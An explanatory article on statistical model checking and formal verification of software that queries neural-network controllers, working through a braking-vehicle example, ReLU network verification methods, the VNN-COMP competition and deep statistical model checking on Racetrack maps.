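# Statistical model checking of control software that queries a neural network

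## A program that asks a neural network what to do

Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates how likely a system is to behave as required. An engineer runs the system many times, usually in simulation, checks each run against a precisely worded requirement, and uses the share of runs that pass to estimate the probability of passing, with a stated margin of error. The method dates from the early 2000s. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied it to newer control programs that query a neural network about each action as they steer a vehicle, a robot or an industrial process.

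Such a program works in a cycle. It reads the sensors, packs the readings into a list of numbers (the input vector), passes that list to the network and receives another list of numbers. It turns this output into a command for the brakes or the motor, sometimes after checking or replacing it. Commonly, the program updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between, while the vehicle keeps moving. Control engineers call this a zero-order hold, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) also assumes it.

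A program that queries a neural network also needs ordinary code to prepare the network's inputs and interpret its outputs. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) trained networks to drive a simulated vehicle round a track drawn on a grid. Four integers, two for position and two for velocity, fully describe the vehicle's motion. The network takes 15 inputs: these four integers, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. Code must compute the last eleven from the map. The network has nine outputs, one for each permitted change of velocity, and code must convert them into a single command. An error in either step can make the drive fail even if the network is flawless.

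A result about one part of such a system may not hold for another, so the terms need strict definitions. The *network* is the trained neural network alone, a function f that assigns an output to every input. The *surrounding program* is all the code that prepares the inputs, calls the network, and filters, overrides or carries out its output. The *controller* is the network and the surrounding program together. The *closed loop* is the controller and its environment affecting each other at every step. For example, a command changes the speed, and the new speed becomes part of the next input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a learned controller shapes its own later inputs. By contrast, the label an image classifier gives one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

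### A vehicle and a wall

A toy case is enough to make these terms concrete. A vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its state consists of two integers, the gap d to the wall and the speed v. At each step the controller picks an action a from {−1, 0, +1}, that is, brake, hold or accelerate, and the state changes as follows:

v′ = v + a

d′ = d − v′

The speed changes first, and the vehicle then moves at the new speed. It crashes if the gap d falls below 0.

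Suppose training has produced a network that holds the speed when d ≥ v(v+1)/2 and brakes otherwise. Holding for one more step uses up v units of the gap, and braking on every step after that uses up v−1, then v−2, and so on down to 1, for a total of v(v+1)/2. So the network holds its speed as long as one more step at that speed still leaves room to stop, provided that the brakes work. It never accelerates, although the model allows it to.

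The surrounding program does as little as possible for now. It hands d and v to the network unchanged and passes the resulting action on to the brakes. From a start at d = 6 and v = 3 the closed loop then goes through these states:

| State (d, v) | Threshold v(v+1)/2 | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 6 | hold | (3, 3) |
| (3, 3) | 6 | brake | (1, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 3 | brake | (0, 1) |
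| (0, 1) | 1 | brake | (0, 0) |

At (0, 0) the threshold is 0, the network outputs "hold", and the vehicle stays where it is, right up against the wall.

In the noisy version the road is slippery. Each braking attempt fails with probability 0.2, independently of earlier attempts, and after a failure the speed stays the same for that step. Gros and colleagues use a similar example in two dimensions, a vehicle on a track. Their vehicle also changes each component of its velocity by −1, 0 or +1 per step, and in most of their experiments an action fails to take effect with probability 0.2, but the failure can affect any change of velocity, not only braking.

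### Runs, properties and the role of chance

A *run* is one execution of the closed loop from a start state until the loop ends or reaches a step limit. The four rows of the table make up one run. It is the only run from (6, 3) without noise, but noise makes several runs possible, some more probable than others.

A *property*, written φ, is a statement that is true or false of a run. For the vehicle, φ will be "the vehicle comes to rest and d never falls below 0". Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, treat each simulated run as a coin toss with an unknown bias, counting 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. This requires being able to decide φ after a finite time, which is why many analyses impose a step limit. The braking example doesn't need one because every step at a speed above zero shortens the gap by at least one unit, so a vehicle that starts at d =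 6 stops or crashes within seven steps.

The probabilities of the runs usually come from a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In state (3, 3) of the noisy example, braking leads to (1, 2) with probability 0.8 and to (0, 3) with probability 0.2. Holding always leads to (0, 3), and accelerating immediately drives the vehicle into the wall.

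The MDP does not specify which of these actions comes next, so the probability of a crash from (3, 3) depends on the controller. Once a controller fixes the action in every state, only chance determines what happens next. The result is a *Markov chain*, in which every run has a definite probability. With the braking network as the controller, (3, 3) leads to (1, 2) with probability 0.8 and to (0, 3) with probability 0.2.

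Sampling requires this step. Legay and Delahaye warn that the statistical approach does not work on models that mix chance with open choices, because a simulator has no distribution to draw from when it reaches an open choice. In the braking example, the network removes the open choices. The simulator only needs the network's action for the current state, so it can treat the network as a closed box.

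### Two questions about safety

"Is the controller safe?" can mean at least two quite different things. One is a question about the function f. Fix a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs that would be unsafe for those inputs. Then:

Is f(x) outside Y for every x in X?

Marzari and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. X contains every reading the sensor could give, within its noise limits, when an obstacle is straight ahead, and Y contains the output "forward". A single reading in X that produces "forward" refutes the claim. For the braking network, X could be the states with d < v(v+1)/2 and Y the two actions other than braking.

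Anyone can read off the answer for the vehicle from its one-line rule, but trained networks are not that simple. The networks Gros and colleagues used are small by current standards, with two inner layers of 64 units each, yet they contain 5,769 adjustable numbers between their 15 inputs and 9 outputs. X may well contain infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot establish a positive answer, which requires a mathematical proof.

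The other question concerns the closed loop:

Is the probability that a run satisfies φ at least p?

For the vehicle, p = 0.99 means that at most one run in a hundred may hit the wall. In a variant without the threshold, the task is to find the probability itself. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) calls these the qualitative and quantitative forms of the problem. The qualitative form leads to a statistical test and the quantitative form to an estimate.

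The probability p is easy to confuse with the confidence of its estimate. The probability of a crash depends on the vehicle and its slippery road, whether or not anyone runs a simulation, while *confidence* describes the procedure that estimates that probability. Because a finite sample can be unrepresentative, the estimate comes with an error bound ε and an error probability δ (some papers write κ). The estimate lies within ε of the true value except with probability at most δ. Gros and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which is a confidence of 95%. If their method estimated the probability of a safe run at 0.97, they would claim that the true value lies between 0.96 and 0.98, and the method would be off by more than 0.01 at most one time in twenty. More runs reduce ε and δ but don't make the vehicle safer.

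One of the two questions is about the network f alone, while the other also covers the code around it and a model of the world in which brakes fail with probability 0.2.

The question about f concerns one call of the network, whereas the question about runs concerns a whole history of calls, in which early actions limit what later ones can achieve. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is already going too fast when it nears an obstacle. Even the right action then comes too late, because the mistake was made several steps earlier.

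*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example of the same gap from Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the player must cross the ice without falling into a hole. A network might copy an expert's move in every state except one, where its move leads into a hole. It would be nearly perfect when scored state by state, but it could still play badly because its results depend on how many runs pass through that state, which may well lie on the main route.

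Finally, a positive answer about f holds without exception within X, whereas a positive answer about runs, if it comes from sampling, allows up to 1 − p of all runs to fail and carries a risk δ of being wrong altogether. The answer about f addresses a narrower question, however, so it is not simply the better one.

An analysis can cover a single call to the network or a whole run, and it can seek a probability or a proof. These choices are independent, and Marzari and colleagues treat them as separate axes in their survey. For example, one can estimate the probability that a single call gives an unsafe output when its inputs vary at random. One can also try to prove that no run reaches an unsafe state, as Kresse and colleagues do by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. Marzari and colleagues find that the most mature tools are network verifiers, which analyze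 single calls. Analyzing whole runs is harder and has no standard benchmarks yet.

### From circuits to neural controllers

In its original form, model checking uses an algorithm, without statistics, to decide whether an abstract model, say of a circuit, satisfies a formal specification. If the model doesn't, the algorithm produces a run that shows the fault. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in their *Turing Lecture* for the 2007 award, trace the method to papers that the first two wrote in the United States in 1981 and that Sifakis wrote independently in France. Its main difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with every component added to the model. Clarke, in *Model Checking*, described his work on this "state explosion problem" as a quest of 27 years. Methods that compute exact probabilities for systems that involve chance have the same problem.

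In the early 2000s, Younes and Simmons's *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* proposed generating sample runs and using a statistical test to decide whether φ holds with at least a given probability. The verdict may be wrong, but the user can set limits in advance on the probability of each kind of error. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha's *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (2004) extended the idea to systems already in service, which an analyst can watch but not restart at will. Their algorithm may return "don't know" when the recorded runs are inconclusive.

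Gros and colleagues applied statistical model checking to neural controllers in a 2020 conference paper, which they expanded for a journal in 2022, and called the approach deep statistical model checking. They justified it by saying that earlier work on verifying networks had dealt only with a single input-output call. Kresse and colleagues cite proofs about whole closed loops from 2018 and 2019, so that claim was a little too broad. However, those proofs push sets of states through the network itself, whereas the sampling method needs only the network's outputs.

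## What a proof about the network alone establishes

To prove that f(x) lies outside Y for every input x in X, a verifier has to use the network's inner structure. Most networks in this field consist of layers of small units. Each unit forms a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. A unit with a positive sum is *active* and passes the sum on unchanged. A unit with a negative sum is *inactive* and outputs 0. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units the whole network is a linear function, and linear functions are easy to analyze. The trouble is that the pattern changes from input to input.

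Two units are enough to show how verifiers deal with this. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2.

For x up to 1, only the first unit is active, so y = x. For larger x, both units are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1]. Suppose outputs below −0.5 are unsafe, so the claim to prove is y ≥ −0.5.

### Searching for a counterexample

*Constraint solving* starts from the opposite of the claim. The verifier writes down 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, y < −0.5 and the network's equations, and looks for an x that satisfies all of them at once. Each unit adds an either-or: either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. Two units give four cases:

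| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x |
| inactive | inactive | 0 only | 0 |
| inactive | active | none | none |

Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities, so linear programming can decide whether they have a solution. None of the four cases allows y < −0.5, so the claim holds for every x in [0, 2]. If a case had a solution, its x would be a counterexample, and running the network once on that x would confirm it.

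A network with n units has 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Solvers skip most of them, because one contradiction often eliminates many cases at once. In the example, the first unit can't be inactive while the second is active. If these two units were part of a larger network, that conflict would rule out a quarter of all cases.

Such shortcuts don't always help. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. A test set described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Its designer turned random logical formulas, built from clauses of three variables, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each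 network can produce a certain output exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

### Pushing bounds through the layers

*Bound propagation* computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, rather than searching for a counterexample. The simplest version uses intervals. If x lies in [0, 2], then ReLU(x) also lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting these intervals gives the range [−1, 2] for y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

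This is three times as wide as the true range. The lower end, −1, combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x = 0, with ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which requires x = 2. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units receive the same x, and further layers can make the overestimate worse. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units. Intervals give an output range of [−56, 32], while the true range is about −33 to 19.

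If an over-approximation contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe on X, because the true outputs all lie inside the over-approximation. If it lies entirely inside Y, every input in X produces an unsafe output. The survey by Marzari and colleagues bases its formal definition of a violation on this second case, so the absence of a violation under that definition does not prove safety. If only part of the over-approximation lies inside Y, the result is inconclusive. The interval [−1, 2] includes the unsafe outputs between −1 and −0.5, but the interval alone does not show whether the network ever produces them.

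The usual remedy is to split the problem. Cut the inputs at x = 1 and treat each half separately:

- For x in [0, 1], the second unit is inactive throughout, so y lies in [0, 1].
- For x in [1, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2].

Neither range contains anything below 0, which proves y ≥ −0.5. The upper bound is still 2. For any piece of width w lying between 1 and 2, intervals always give [1 − w, 1 + w], so enough splitting would prove y ≤ 1.01, but no finite amount would prove y ≤ 1, even though it is true.

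Straight-line bounds are tighter than intervals because they still depend on x. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between the lines αz and (z + 1)/2, for any slope α between 0 and 1. With z = x − 1, the upper line is x/2. Since ReLU(x) = x on [0, 2], this gives y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0. Setting α = 1 gives the upper bound y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Together, these bounds give the exact range [0, 1] without splitting. The choice of slope matters, since α = 0 would make the upper bound 2 again. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

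Larger networks generally need splitting as well as bounds. This combination is called *branch and bound*. The verifier computes bounds, stops if they settle the claim, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats. It can split the input region, or it can fix one unit as active in one branch and inactive in the other. Splitting on units reintroduces the case analysis of constraint solving, but only where the bounds are too loose to settle the claim.

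### Aircraft advisories, then and now

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2017 together with Reluplex, a constraint solver for ReLU networks. It has 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network's five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The surrounding program issues the advisory with the lowest score. In one property that Cordeiro and colleagues cite, the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A verifier receives this property as a range for each input and a condition on which score is lowest.

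Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per instance and never finished some. In the 2026 competition each instance had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools decided all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. All of these results concern single advisories, so they don't establish whether two aircraft stay apart through a whole encounter, which depends on the closed loop.

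The competition itself, VNN-COMP, has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. The results vary a good deal from one benchmark to another:

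| Benchmark | Network | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | fully connected, 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN (generated camera images) | convolutional or transformer, 0.5 to 68 million parameters, 5 inputs | 20 of 21 |
| CORA (image classification) | fully connected, 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters, 784 or 3,072 inputs | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | residual, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 3,072 inputs | 160 of 200 |
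| Challenging certified training (image classification) | convolutional | 38 of 60 |

Size alone doesn't explain these differences. The cGAN networks are the largest in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, and within small ranges. Designers also choose how hard to make a benchmark. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images that a simple bound-propagation method could already verify.

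Today's tools handle fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and to some extent transformers. Transformers are difficult because their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, so the network remains nonlinear even when the pattern of active units is fixed. The transformers in the competition's ViT benchmark have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. These counts probably miss some errors, because the competition's organizers notice a wrongly reported proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains deliberately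 hidden counterexamples. A more thorough solution is for the verifier to output a certificate that a small, separate program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe such a mechanism in the verifier Marabou. The organizers would like to require certificates eventually.

The competition is about verifying single calls to a network. Marzari and colleagues call this *step-wise* verification, and they call the verification of whole runs *multi-step*. Their survey also compares methods by the strength of their guarantees and by whether they work on trained control networks without major reformulation. Only three entries in its table are multi-step.

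### From one call to every step

A step-wise proof can still yield safety over time, if other facts support it. The noiseless braking example shows how. Recall that v′ = v + a and d′ = d − v′. Let I be the set of states with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is the distance that the vehicle still covers if it brakes at every step from now on. Suppose a verifier has proved the following property of the network, called N here: in every state of I, the network chooses an action a only when

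d ≥ (v + a)(v + a + 1)/2.

Then I is an *invariant*, a set that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. Since v + a is the new speed v′, property N gives d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. The vehicle then moves v′ units closer to the wall, so

d′ = d − v′ ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2 − v′ = v′(v′ − 1)/2.

This is the condition for the next state to be in I. The same argument applies at every later step. Because v(v − 1)/2 is never negative for a whole number v, the gap d is never negative in I. The start state (6, 3) is in I because 6 ≥ 3, so the vehicle never hits the wall.

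Network verifiers are built to check claims like N. At v = 3, N requires the network to brake when d is 3, 4 or 5, allows it to brake or hold from 6 to 9, and allows any action from 10 on. With a top speed and a maximum gap, N becomes a finite list of queries, each with a range of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The braking network satisfies all of them. A vehicle that starts at d = 6 must either stop or crash, and since this one does not crash, it comes to rest. The full property φ therefore holds on every run from (6, 3).

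The network proof supplied only N. The argument also needed a model of the dynamics, an invariant, and inputs that accurately describe the state.

The dynamics came from two equations that hold by definition, but a model of a real machine's dynamics is an approximation. One competition benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so a proof on it applies to that network's approximation of the equations.

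Finding the invariant took some insight even for a vehicle with two state variables. For harder systems, researchers train a second network to mark out the safe set and must also verify that network. The cersyve benchmark does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the dynamics, the controller and the learned safe set into one large network, so that an ordinary step-wise verifier can check whether any state in the safe set has a successor outside it. Three tools decided all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

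Suppose the network's input is wrong because the sensor reports a gap one unit too large. In state (5, 3), the network then receives (6, 3) and holds the speed. The vehicle moves to (2, 3), which is outside I, and even full braking cannot keep it safe. Property N still holds, because the network's output is correct for (6, 3). To guard against such errors, Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a whole program into three parts. The first shows that the network has its property. The second shows that the property still holds when the code that encodes the inputs and decodes the outputs is included, and the third shows that the rest of the program then behaves as required.

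The encoding can also cause false alarms. If a program represents "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, a verifier may search the whole range from 0 to 1 and report a counterexample at 0.97, a value the program never sends.

### One failed braking attempt

On the slippery road, the proof can no longer assume that v′ = v + a. If the network brakes and the brakes fail, the speed stays at v and the gap shrinks to d − v. The new state is in I only if d − v ≥ v(v − 1)/2, or equivalently d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. But the network brakes only when d < v(v + 1)/2, so every failed attempt takes the vehicle out of I. Outside I, it can't stop in time even if the brakes work from then on. From (3, 3), one failure leads to (0, 3), where the vehicle is at the wall and needs at least three more units to stop.

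A more cautious network would help to some extent. If at most one attempt could fail in any run, a vehicle that braked immediately from (6, 3) would always stop in time. But the slippery road doesn't limit the number of failures. Three failures in a row from (6, 3) carry the vehicle at least nine units, whatever the controller does, so every controller crashes with a probability of at least 0.2³ = 0.008. Therefore no invariant that excludes crashes can contain the start state, and only the probability of a crash remains to be determined.

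### Probabilities for a single call

Step-wise methods can produce probabilities too. Mangal, Nori and Orso argued in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs, so a proof for every input is unnecessary. They suggested sampling inputs from a distribution and using symbolic analysis to reduce the number of samples.

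Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli's PT-LiRPA combines sampling with bound propagation. At each layer, it runs the network on random inputs from X and uses the smallest and largest values it observes at each unit as that unit's range. It then draws the usual straight lines over these narrower ranges. In the two-unit example, sampled outputs would cover almost exactly [0, 1], where intervals gave [−1, 2].

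A sampled range can be too narrow, however, so it is not an over-approximation. Its guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose the inputs that give a unit its lowest values make up a share 1 − R of X. The probability that n random inputs all miss them is Rⁿ, which is just under 1% for R = 0.999 and n = 4,603. So with 99% confidence, at most one input in a thousand produces a value below the smallest one observed. To bound how far below it such values can fall, the paper uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. With at least 99% confidence, Marzari and colleagues certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as those that worst-case methods could certify. Their verdicts look like ordinary proofs of robustness but have a small chance of being wrong.

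Recurrent networks raise a further difficulty. Their output depends on both the current observation and a memory called the *hidden state*, a list of numbers that the network updates at every call. A verifier that puts a box around all conceivable hidden states includes many that no actual history could produce.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this with a method called RNN-ProVe. The method records which hidden states occur in which situations during training and uses the records to train a classifier that recognizes feasible ones. For a situation of interest, it then draws hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest make the network choose an undesired action. The error bound is the sum of the classifier's measured error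 rate and the sampling errors. For a total error of 5% at 99.9% confidence, with a classifier that is right 99% of the time, the method needs about 10,400 samples to check the classifier and as many again to estimate the share of violations.

On a 4 × 4 grid where an agent must avoid obstacles, the violation rate was 23.87% with random hidden states and 1.42% with the classifier. A much slower calculation with exact knowledge of the feasible states gave 1.44%. On a 16 × 16 grid the slower calculation ran out of time, and RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% with an error bound of 2.61%, which does not rule out a rate of zero. As Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge, the result depends on how well the training runs covered the feasible histories. If a history never came up in training, the classifier may reject its hidden state, and any violation from that state then goes uncounted.

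Neither method gives the probability of an accident. PT-LiRPA's guarantee is about shares of an input region. RNN-ProVe reports a share of the feasible hidden states in a given situation, and it gives a hidden state that occurs in every run no more weight than one that occurs in one run in a million.

In the braking example without noise, 50 states have d from 0 to 9 and v from 0 to 4. Two networks could each hold speed in just one state where they should brake, the first in (3, 3) and the second in (9, 4). For a state drawn at random from the 50, each network would be wrong with probability 0.02. But every run from (6, 3) passes through (3, 3) and none passes through (9, 4), so from (6, 3) the first network would always crash and the second never would.

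Converting such a share into a bound on accidents requires extra information. Let q be the flawed share of the box, and suppose that at every step of a run, each state is at most c times as probable as it would be under a random draw. Then the probability of meeting a flaw within T steps is at most T·c·q. In the example, the vehicle is certain to be in (3, 3) at the second step, so c = 50. With q = 0.02, the product c·q is already 1, so the bound is uninformative. Finding a useful value of c requires knowing which states the closed loop visits, and anyone who can simulate enough runs to learn this can also count the crashes directly.

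## Running the whole loop with the network making the decisions

Counting crashes requires only an executable model of the environment and a way to call the network. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) combines the two and describes the result as a straightforward extension of statistical model checking. An MDP leaves the choice of action open in every state, and in deep statistical model checking (DSMC) the network makes that choice. Many existing simulators chose at random instead. On the paper's test race track, a car steered at random reaches the goal less than one time in ten unless it starts right beside the goal.

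One estimate takes these steps:

1. Set the model to its start state s.
2. Pass s to the network and take the action a that it ranks highest.
3. If the model does not allow a in s, end the run as *stalled*.
4. Otherwise draw the next state at random, using the MDP's probabilities for action a in state s.
5. End the run if the new state is a goal or a failure, or if the run has reached the step limit. If not, return to step 2 with the new state.
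6. Check whether the run satisfies φ and record a 1 or a 0.
7. Start again from step 1 until there are enough runs for the chosen ε and δ. The share of 1s is the estimate.

### The braking loop, run by run

In the noisy braking example, step 4 involves chance only when the network brakes. The simulator can draw a number between 0 and 1 for each attempt and let the brakes work if the number is below 0.8. Four runs from (6, 3) might look like this:

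| Numbers drawn | States (d, v) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31, 0.77, 0.05 | (6, 3), (3, 3), (1, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0) | stops |
| 0.92, 0.40 | (6, 3), (3, 3), (0, 3), (−2, 2) | crash |
| 0.44, 0.85 | (6, 3), (3, 3), (1, 2), (−1, 2) | crash |
| 0.12, 0.63, 0.98 | (6, 3), (3, 3), (1, 2), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | crash |

Four runs are far too few for a useful estimate, but this loop is small enough to calculate the crash probability exactly. The network holds at (6, 3), which uses up the whole margin, so each of the next three braking attempts must succeed to avoid a crash. The probability of a safe run is therefore 0.8³ = 0.512, and the vehicle crashes in 48.8% of runs. The first failure occurs on the first attempt in 20% of all runs, on the second in 16% and on the third in 12.8%. With the same network, the vehicle never crashes from (6, 3) when the brakes always work.

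Some of the crashes would happen under any controller. Braking is never worse than holding here, because a failed attempt leaves the vehicle exactly where holding would have left it, and a successful one leaves it slower and farther from the wall. The best controller therefore brakes at every step until the vehicle stands still. From (6, 3), its first attempt leads to (4, 2) with probability 0.8 and to (3, 3) with probability 0.2. The probabilities of stopping in time from those two states are 95.2% and 51.2%, so the overall probability of a safe run is

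0.8 × 0.952 + 0.2 × 0.512 = 0.864.

Even the best controller crashes in 13.6% of runs. The network's late braking accounts for the other 35 percentage points.

### The chain behind the runs

Write π(s) for the network's action in state s, and T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Together, the MDP and the network *induce* a Markov chain with the transition probabilities

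P(s, s′) = T(s, π(s), s′).

In the braking example, this chain has six states apart from crashes: (6, 3), (3, 3), (1, 2), (0, 3), (0, 1) and (0, 0). DSMC doesn't have to store the whole chain, because the simulator generates each state when a run reaches it and can discard it afterwards. The memory needed therefore doesn't grow with the size of the model. The formula assumes that the network's choice depends only on the current state. A network with memory also induces a Markov chain, but each of its states is the whole history of a run so far.

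The formula is undefined if the action π(s) is not available in s. Gros and colleagues call such a state stalled under the network. They add a state ‡ to the MDP and send every stalled state there with probability 1. A run that enters ‡ cannot leave it, so it can never reach a goal.

Suppose the vehicle has no reverse gear, so it cannot brake at speed 0. Suppose also that a slightly different network brakes whenever d ≤ v(v + 1)/2, where the original brakes only when d < v(v + 1)/2. At (0, 0) this network selects braking, which is unavailable, so the run stalls with the vehicle stationary against the wall but undamaged. The run counts as a success if φ is already satisfied when the speed reaches 0, but not if φ requires the loop to continue.

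A programmer could prevent stalling by falling back on the best available action. Gros and colleagues chose not to because they wanted to measure the quality of the network itself, and they count choosing an unavailable action as a defect. They note that strictly ruling out such choices during training is hard even for a simple linear classifier, because it leads to a non-convex optimization problem, which has no efficient solution in general. The network can't make this mistake on their race track, where the car may choose any of its nine actions at every step.

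A run that reaches the step limit has neither succeeded nor failed, so the analyst must also decide how to score it. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which evaluates neural policies over 600 steps in 512 parallel simulations, counts unfinished runs as failures. That is the cautious choice when φ means "reach the goal without crashing". If the analyst wants the probability of a crash instead, an unfinished run counts as crash-free, and a car that never leaves the start line looks perfectly safe. Reaching the goal is therefore the stricter test. If a run hits the limit with probability 1%, removing the limit can change the result by at most one percentage point.

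### A closed box in an open world

DSMC uses the network only in step 2, which requires just a forward evaluation, the computation of outputs from inputs. A decision forest or a handwritten rule would work just as well in place of the network. Gros and colleagues trained their networks with standard software, exported the weights to a file, and added a short evaluation routine to modes, the statistical model checker in the Modest Toolset, a collection of verification programs. The project's web page, Perspicuous Computing's *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, links to the trained weights, training scripts and log files so others can repeat the analysis.

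The environment has to be fully specified. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that DSMC accepts a black-box policy but requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem. The existing implementation reads models in JANI, a file format that several model checkers share. The modeler has to know or assume the probability that the brakes fail, for example, and write it into the model.

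DSMC also assumes that the network's input is the model's state. The race-track networks come close enough to this because the same state always produces the same inputs. Eleven of their 15 inputs are distances that code computes from the map, but the car's position and velocity determine all of these distances. If the network took camera images as input, the model would also need a function that turns each state into an image. Gros and colleagues left that case to future work.

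The method can handle a faulty sensor if the model includes the fault. In the braking example, the simulator could add a random error to d before each call to the network, and every run would still have a definite probability. If the model leaves the error out, the network always receives the true gap, and no number of runs will show how it behaves when the reading is wrong.

### Three race tracks

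Gros and colleagues use Racetrack as their case study. It began as a pen-and-paper game and later became a standard problem in AI research. A car starts at rest on a grid and has to cross a goal line without crashing. It crashes if it leaves the grid or if the straight path between two successive positions crosses a wall. There is no other traffic, the road conditions never change, and the car's exact position and speed are known. The study uses three maps, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring, and trains each network on a single map.

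The networks had two inner layers of 64 units and learned by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network estimates how much reward will follow each action. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and crashing lost between 20 and 50. To encourage short routes, a discount factor of 0.99 reduced the value of later rewards by 1% per step. Gros and colleagues chose these values because training worked well with them. With larger penalties for crashing, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they learned to crash quickly.

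A network can therefore score well in training without being safe. Suppose a fast route takes 30 steps and ends in a crash 10% of the time, while a careful route takes 60 steps and ends in a crash 2% of the time. With a penalty of 50 points, the expected rewards are

- fast route: (0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 50) × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 63
- careful route: (0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 50) × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 53

Training would favor the fast route, even though it leads to a crash five times as often. DSMC can estimate the crash probability directly, regardless of the reward used in training.

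Gros and colleagues ran a separate analysis from every cell of the road, with a starting speed of 0 and a 20% chance that each action would fail. They used ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence and limited each run to 10,000 steps, then plotted the results as a heat map of each track. On Barto-small, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On Barto-big and Ring, it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the road, even though the networks for those tracks had the highest training rewards. The risk generally grew with distance from the goal, but on Barto-small it was also fairly high in the left turn just before the goal line.

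The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. Barto-big measures 30 by 33 cells, some of them wall. If each of several hundred estimates has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01, a couple of dozen may be off by that much. These errors hardly matter when a whole stretch of road is red, but they make the color of a single cell less reliable.

### Harder roads and longer training

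As a stress test, Gros and colleagues raised the failure probability on Barto-big from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. This time they estimated the network's probability of reaching the goal and compared it with the highest probability any controller could achieve, which an exact model checker computed from the MDP. The network matched the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere.

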